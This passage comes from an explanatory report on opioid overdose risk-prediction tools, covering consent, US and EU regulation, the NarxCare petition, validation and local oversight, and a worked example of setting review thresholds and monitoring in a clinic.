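An area forecast also cannot guide a clinician, who has to ask patients to find out whether they need treatment. If the selected areas held a fifth of Rhode Island's 1.1 million residents, about one resident in 2,700 died of an overdose in six months, compared with about one in 8,500 elsewhere. The risk was three times as high but still tiny for the average resident, so a doctor who withheld opioids because of a patient's address would almost always be wrong.

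### Scoring a whole population

Models can also predict for individuals across an entire population. In *Population-level individualized prospective prediction of opioid overdose using machine learning*, Liu, Pierce and Metes (2025) used de-identified health records to score about four million people in the Canadian province of Alberta. They trained a model on records from 2017 to predict overdoses in 2018, then tested it on each of the next three years. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was between 81.6% and 85.0%. The leading predictors included treatment for drug or alcohol use, depression, anxiety and related disorders, and superficial skin injuries.

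Unlike most of the American models, this one included people without an opioid prescription. It also remained accurate in later years, including the start of the pandemic. But balanced accuracy does not reflect how rare overdoses are. If sensitivity and specificity were both 84% and one resident in 1,000 overdosed in a year, the model would flag about 643,000 people, too many for any health service to follow up individually, and about 3,400 of them would overdose.

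Liu and colleagues suggest that the predictions could inform both targeted interventions and policy planning, which raise different questions about consent. For planning, a health authority could add up the predicted risks in each district and then delete the individual scores, which would produce an area forecast without showing anyone's score to a doctor. Clear public notice would probably be enough if the authority published the purpose, used large enough districts and barred any later attempt to identify people.

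To use the scores in care, someone would have to link them to names again or run the model on identifiable records. People whose de-identified records helped build the model have not agreed to either. Before scoring begins, the health service should tell patients directly which records it will use, who will see the result and how to challenge it. It should also tell them that a visit for depression or a skin injury can raise an overdose score, since few people would guess this. Patients should be able to refuse without losing care, and refusal must not count as a sign of risk.

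Requiring consent in advance would exclude everyone who never replied, so notifying patients and giving them an easy way to refuse is a reasonable compromise if only the patient's own clinician sees the score and uses it to start a conversation. An unexpected phone call or letter about overdose could reveal a suspicion of drug use to a partner or parent, so the health service should get the person's permission first. Without permission, it could still offer naloxone to every household in a district, so that receiving the offer reveals nothing about any one of them.

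## What checks should a tool pass before and after a health service adopts it?

A US health service can buy an opioid risk score that no regulator has reviewed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence for some of these tools, but its current guidance doesn't make clear which ones. European law requires more of manufacturers. Neither regulatory system can establish how well a tool will work with a particular clinic's patients and staff, so the health service has to check that itself.

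### When US law treats a risk score as a medical device

Software can be a medical device under US law, in which case its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, list four criteria that exempt software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
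- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, but does not direct the decision.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A score calculated from prescriptions and diagnoses should meet the first two criteria. It is harder to say whether the score directs a decision and whether a busy clinician can really review its basis.

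In its 2022 guidance, the FDA considered any risk score for a specific condition too specific for the software producing it to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Its examples of devices included software that identifies patients with a possible opioid addiction from their medical information, family history, prescription patterns and location. McElfresh and colleagues took the guidance to mean that the agency had marked NarxCare for future regulation.

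Critics, including a senior senator, argued that the 2022 guidance added conditions Congress had not written and discouraged new products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. The new version drops the wording that excluded risk scores, as the law firm McDermott notes in *FDA loosens the reins*. It also removes the opioid example.

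Under the current text, which the FDA (2026) reissued with a small correction on 29 January, software that gives a single specific output is still legally a device. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, it does not intend to enforce them for a tool that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it, because a clinician would have too little time to review the reasoning.

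A score for the risk of overdose within a year looks much like the heart example, so many opioid tools may now escape enforcement. Some could still fail the independent-review test. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, and a warning when a patient's data are incomplete. It counts one breast-screening tool as a device partly because the tool does not show clinicians which variables most influenced each recommendation. A neural network that processes clinical notes and displays only an alert could fail for the same reason. Bamboo Health has published NarxCare's inputs and approximate weights, but a busy pharmacist has little time to study them.

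Software that makes recommendations to patients or their families does not qualify for the exemption. This matters for relapse-warning apps, although other FDA policies may spare low-risk ones.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's January decisions a significant shift, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes to the guidance incremental. The change is large for opioid scores, because the 2022 wording covered all of them, whereas the new approach depends on the details of each product. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA could still act against a tool that harmed patients.

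Sheppard Mullin also reports that on 7 January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which McElfresh and colleagues had drawn on for their own standards. Three weeks later the FDA reissued its decision support guidance, which still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

### The petition against NarxCare

In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit group, petitioned the FDA to declare the NarxCare software a misbranded device, a legal term that covers devices with inadequate labelling and those whose makers have not notified the agency as required. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the group also wanted a warning letter, a mandatory recall, and a notice telling health care providers not to use the scores.

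Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* reports that Bamboo Health replied that NarxCare was "expressly exempt" because it makes no clinical recommendations. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, told Axios that the company was splitting hairs. The company's argument was weak under the guidance at the time, which counted a risk score as a specific output with or without accompanying advice.

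The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July 2023 as outside the scope of its petition process, without deciding whether NarxCare is a device. Inside Health Policy reports that the agency said a citizen petition could not trigger enforcement, but that it would investigate the group's information. Neither Anson nor Inside Health Policy reports a result from the investigation. In May 2025, Awesome Capital's *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* described a group of clinicians and pain patients seeking a formal FDA review of NarxCare.

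Ben Zegarelli, a lawyer who specialises in medical devices, told Axios that a decision against the company could conflict with some state laws, because NarxCare runs inside state prescription databases.

### Discrimination law and European rules

US anti-discrimination law places duties on the organisation that uses a tool, whether or not the FDA regulates the manufacturer. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", from simple checklists to AI. From 1 May 2025, it required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

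NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score uses sex, age and past medication for opioid use disorder (OUD), and the medication history could count as a measure of disability. A hospital that shows doctors this score therefore has to consider whether it leads to discrimination, even though the hospital did not design the formula.

The rule's duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, which leaves an important gap. A model that reads clinical notes can miss more Black patients than white patients without using race as an input. The general ban still applies in that case, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for the problem. The rule also sets no limit on differences in error rates and prescribes no test for measuring them.

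In the European Union, software intended to predict or diagnose disease is a medical device under a regulation that has applied since 2021. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body normally has to assess it before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must also supply clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product once it is on sale. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could with an overdose score. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can avoid the independent assessment if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

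The EU's AI Act adds requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. These requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. They were originally due to start applying to them in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

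### Technical and clinical validation

McElfresh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence. Technical validation tests whether a tool does what its developer claims, including whether the software is reliable and the predictions are accurate in new places and for different groups of patients. Clinical validation tests whether using the tool has the intended effect on patients and staff, and usually requires a trial or pilot study. Before starting either, the developer has to state which decisions the tool should influence and what should improve as a result.

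A tool that predicts risk accurately may still fail to improve care, so both need testing. STORM, the veterans' tool, had its predictions tested by its developers on 1,135,601 veterans. They were nearly everyone with an opioid prescription from the veterans' health service in 2010, so the test covered the kind of patient the tool was for. The service then ran randomised evaluations of programmes built around STORM. For NarxCare, McElfresh and colleagues found no clinical evaluation, and no document that defined which outcome it should improve, such as overdoses, naloxone prescriptions or referrals. Without such a definition, nobody can tell whether the product has succeeded. Several of McElfresh's team work for the veterans' health service, but the team also criticises STORM.

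Frimpong and Hlormenu add a third kind of evidence, on implementation. It covers whether staff accept and use a tool, what it costs, and whether the service can keep it going. They point out that even a fall in relapses or readmissions does not show that implementation succeeded. Clinicians might be ignoring most of the alerts, as they did in the Wisconsin hospital.

### Checks within the health service

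McElfresh and colleagues conclude that US health care providers cannot assume anyone has validated their decision support tools, and should set up their own oversight. They cite programmes at Duke, Stanford and the University of Wisconsin as examples, but warn that no single approach suits every provider.

A committee should approve the tool before any clinician sees a score. For an opioid model, the committee needs people who understand addiction, pain treatment and statistics, as well as patients who have lived with the consequences of being flagged. It should ask the vendor for the recorded outcome the model was trained to predict, the age of the training data and the results of independent tests, and reject the tool if the vendor will not provide them.

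The service should next test the model on its own patients. Analysts can take records as they stood a year ago, calculate each patient's score, and compare the scores with what happened afterwards. They can then run the model on current patients without showing anyone the results, to check that the live data feed works. For both tests, they should report missed cases and false alarms separately for groups such as older people, women and ethnic minorities.

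Small services see too few overdoses to test a model well alone. If a model flagged 38 of the 100 patients who later overdosed, its true sensitivity would probably lie between about 29% and 48%. If it flagged six of 15, the range would be about 20% to 64%, which is too wide to be of much use. Several clinics with similar patients and records could pool their results.

Once the tool is in use, a clinician should review every flag before anyone acts on it. Review won't catch every error, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. The FDA calls this automation bias and says it can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Reviewers can reduce the first error by reading the patient's record and forming an opinion before seeing the score. To reduce the second, the service should tell staff how many overdoses it expects among unflagged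 patients.

After adoption, the service has to monitor both how staff use the tool and how well the model performs. Clinicians who dismiss most alerts within seconds may have alert fatigue, where frequent warnings lead people to ignore all of them. The model can also become less accurate as drugs, patients or record-keeping change. A sudden jump in the number of flags can reveal a fault within weeks, but a fall in accuracy may take a year to detect because the service has to wait for outcomes. The service should also retest the model after any vendor update.

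### Readiness in British addiction services

There is little direct evidence on whether British addiction services could carry out these checks. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* (Amer et al., 2025) is a viewpoint based on the experience of eleven specialists, about half of them at British institutions, and does not measure how many services are ready.

They identify eight challenges for opioid treatment services. Algorithms can be opaque, clinical validation can be missing, and the data may not help improve care. Clinicians have to learn to work with the software and respond to its results, and services have to obtain informed consent, overcome mistrust, and avoid excluding people who lack digital access.

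Amer and the other specialists also describe a difficulty particular to addiction treatment, where clinicians both regulate patients' behaviour and provide patient-centred care. A risk score could strengthen either role. Services also disagree about what counts as success. Some want patients to become abstinent and leave treatment, while others want them to stay on medication and use fewer street drugs. A model trained to predict abstinence and discharge would classify a patient doing well on long-term methadone as a failure. A service therefore has to agree on its aims before choosing which recorded outcome the model should predict.

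Frimpong and Hlormenu cite a 2019 survey of European health professionals that found substantial gaps in their knowledge of, confidence in and use of technology for treating addiction. They give no separate result for Britain, and the survey predates most discussion of AI in addiction services.

### A clinic that can review 50 patients a month

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients with opioid prescriptions, and 100 of them (1%) will overdose within a year unless someone helps them. Its staff can review 50 patients a month, or 600 a year, reviewing each flagged patient once. The model ranks patients about as well as Epic's did in its independent test (c-statistic 0.815). These estimates use the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier ones for Epic's model.

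| Reviews required | Patients flagged in a year | Future overdoses among them | Reviews for each one found | Overdoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a month | 240 | 23 | 10 | 77 |
| 50 a month | 600 | 38 | 16 | 62 |
| 200 a month | 2,400 | 71 | 34 | 29 |

The clinic chooses the threshold that produces 50 reviews a month. Typically, about three of those 50 reviews concern someone who would have overdosed within a year. If the clinic picked 50 patients at random each month, it would find one such person every two months.

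The lowest threshold flags the most people who would overdose, but staff could review only a quarter of all the patients it flags. If they chose that quarter at random, they would find about 18 of the people who would overdose, compared with 38 under a threshold that matched the staff time available. Ignoring staff time when setting a threshold can therefore halve the benefit.

A base rate of 1% is also high. In the Florida clinics described earlier, about one eligible patient in 2,600 was expected to overdose in three months, or about 15 a year among 10,000 patients. With an equally good model, 600 reviews would find about six of those people, or one for every 100 reviews.

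Since at least 47 of every 50 flags are false alarms, the response has to be acceptable to people who were never going to overdose. The clinic writes down this response in advance. A nurse or pharmacist first checks the record for errors and ordinary explanations, such as a recent operation or a prescription for a pet. They then offer the patient naloxone, ask how well the pain treatment is working, and discuss any dangerous combination of medicines. Patients who want help with their opioid use get an appointment for assessment and treatment.

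The clinic bars staff from refusing, reducing or stopping a medicine, or ending a patient's care, on the basis of the score alone. A doctor who changes a prescription must record a reason that would be enough without the score, and discuss it with the patient. Staff could get round this rule by finding another reason afterwards, so the clinic also compares patients just above the threshold for being flagged with those just below it. The two groups should have nearly the same risk, so if many more of the flagged patients lose their medicines, the flag is probably influencing the decisions.

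Before scoring begins, the clinic tells patients about the model and lets them refuse to be scored. It also explains what happens after a flag and when the law could require disclosure to someone outside the clinic, because it can't truthfully promise complete secrecy.

Finally, the clinic names a person who can switch the model off and sets the conditions for doing so. That person suspends the model immediately if a patient loses treatment because of a score or a software change corrupts the data, and also suspends it if reviews fall more than a month behind. At the end of the year, they pause it if fewer than 20 of the 600 flagged patients have overdosed. The clinic expected 38, and chance alone would rarely produce a count below 20. Care that prevented overdoses would also lower the count, so the clinic investigates the reason before deciding whether to restart the model.

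### Cost and delay

These checks take staff time. If each review takes half an hour, 50 reviews a month take 25 hours, on top of the time for testing and monitoring. A small clinic may have nobody who can do the statistics. But a clinic that lacks the resources to check a model may also struggle to respond to its flags, and it could offer naloxone to everyone with an opioid prescription instead.

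It is also wasteful for hundreds of hospitals to repeat tests that a manufacturer could do once, which is a good argument for stronger central regulation, with test results that every hospital can read. The FDA's 2026 guidance may instead leave more of the testing to hospitals where companies no longer have to satisfy the agency. McElfresh and colleagues note that developers are unsure what regulators will require and when, so clear rules could help them too. Hospitals would still need to do some local testing, since a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

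If the tool works, delaying it could lead to deaths. If reviews prevented a quarter of the 38 overdoses in the example, they would prevent nine or ten a year, so a six-month wait would mean about five more overdoses. That would be a serious harm, but the estimate assumes a benefit that no completed trial described here has shown. A test on last year's records might take only weeks, and the clinic can hand out naloxone in the meantime. A large health service that is unwilling to wait could introduce the tool at its clinics in random order, much as the veterans' service did with its case reviews, and measure the effect during the rollout.
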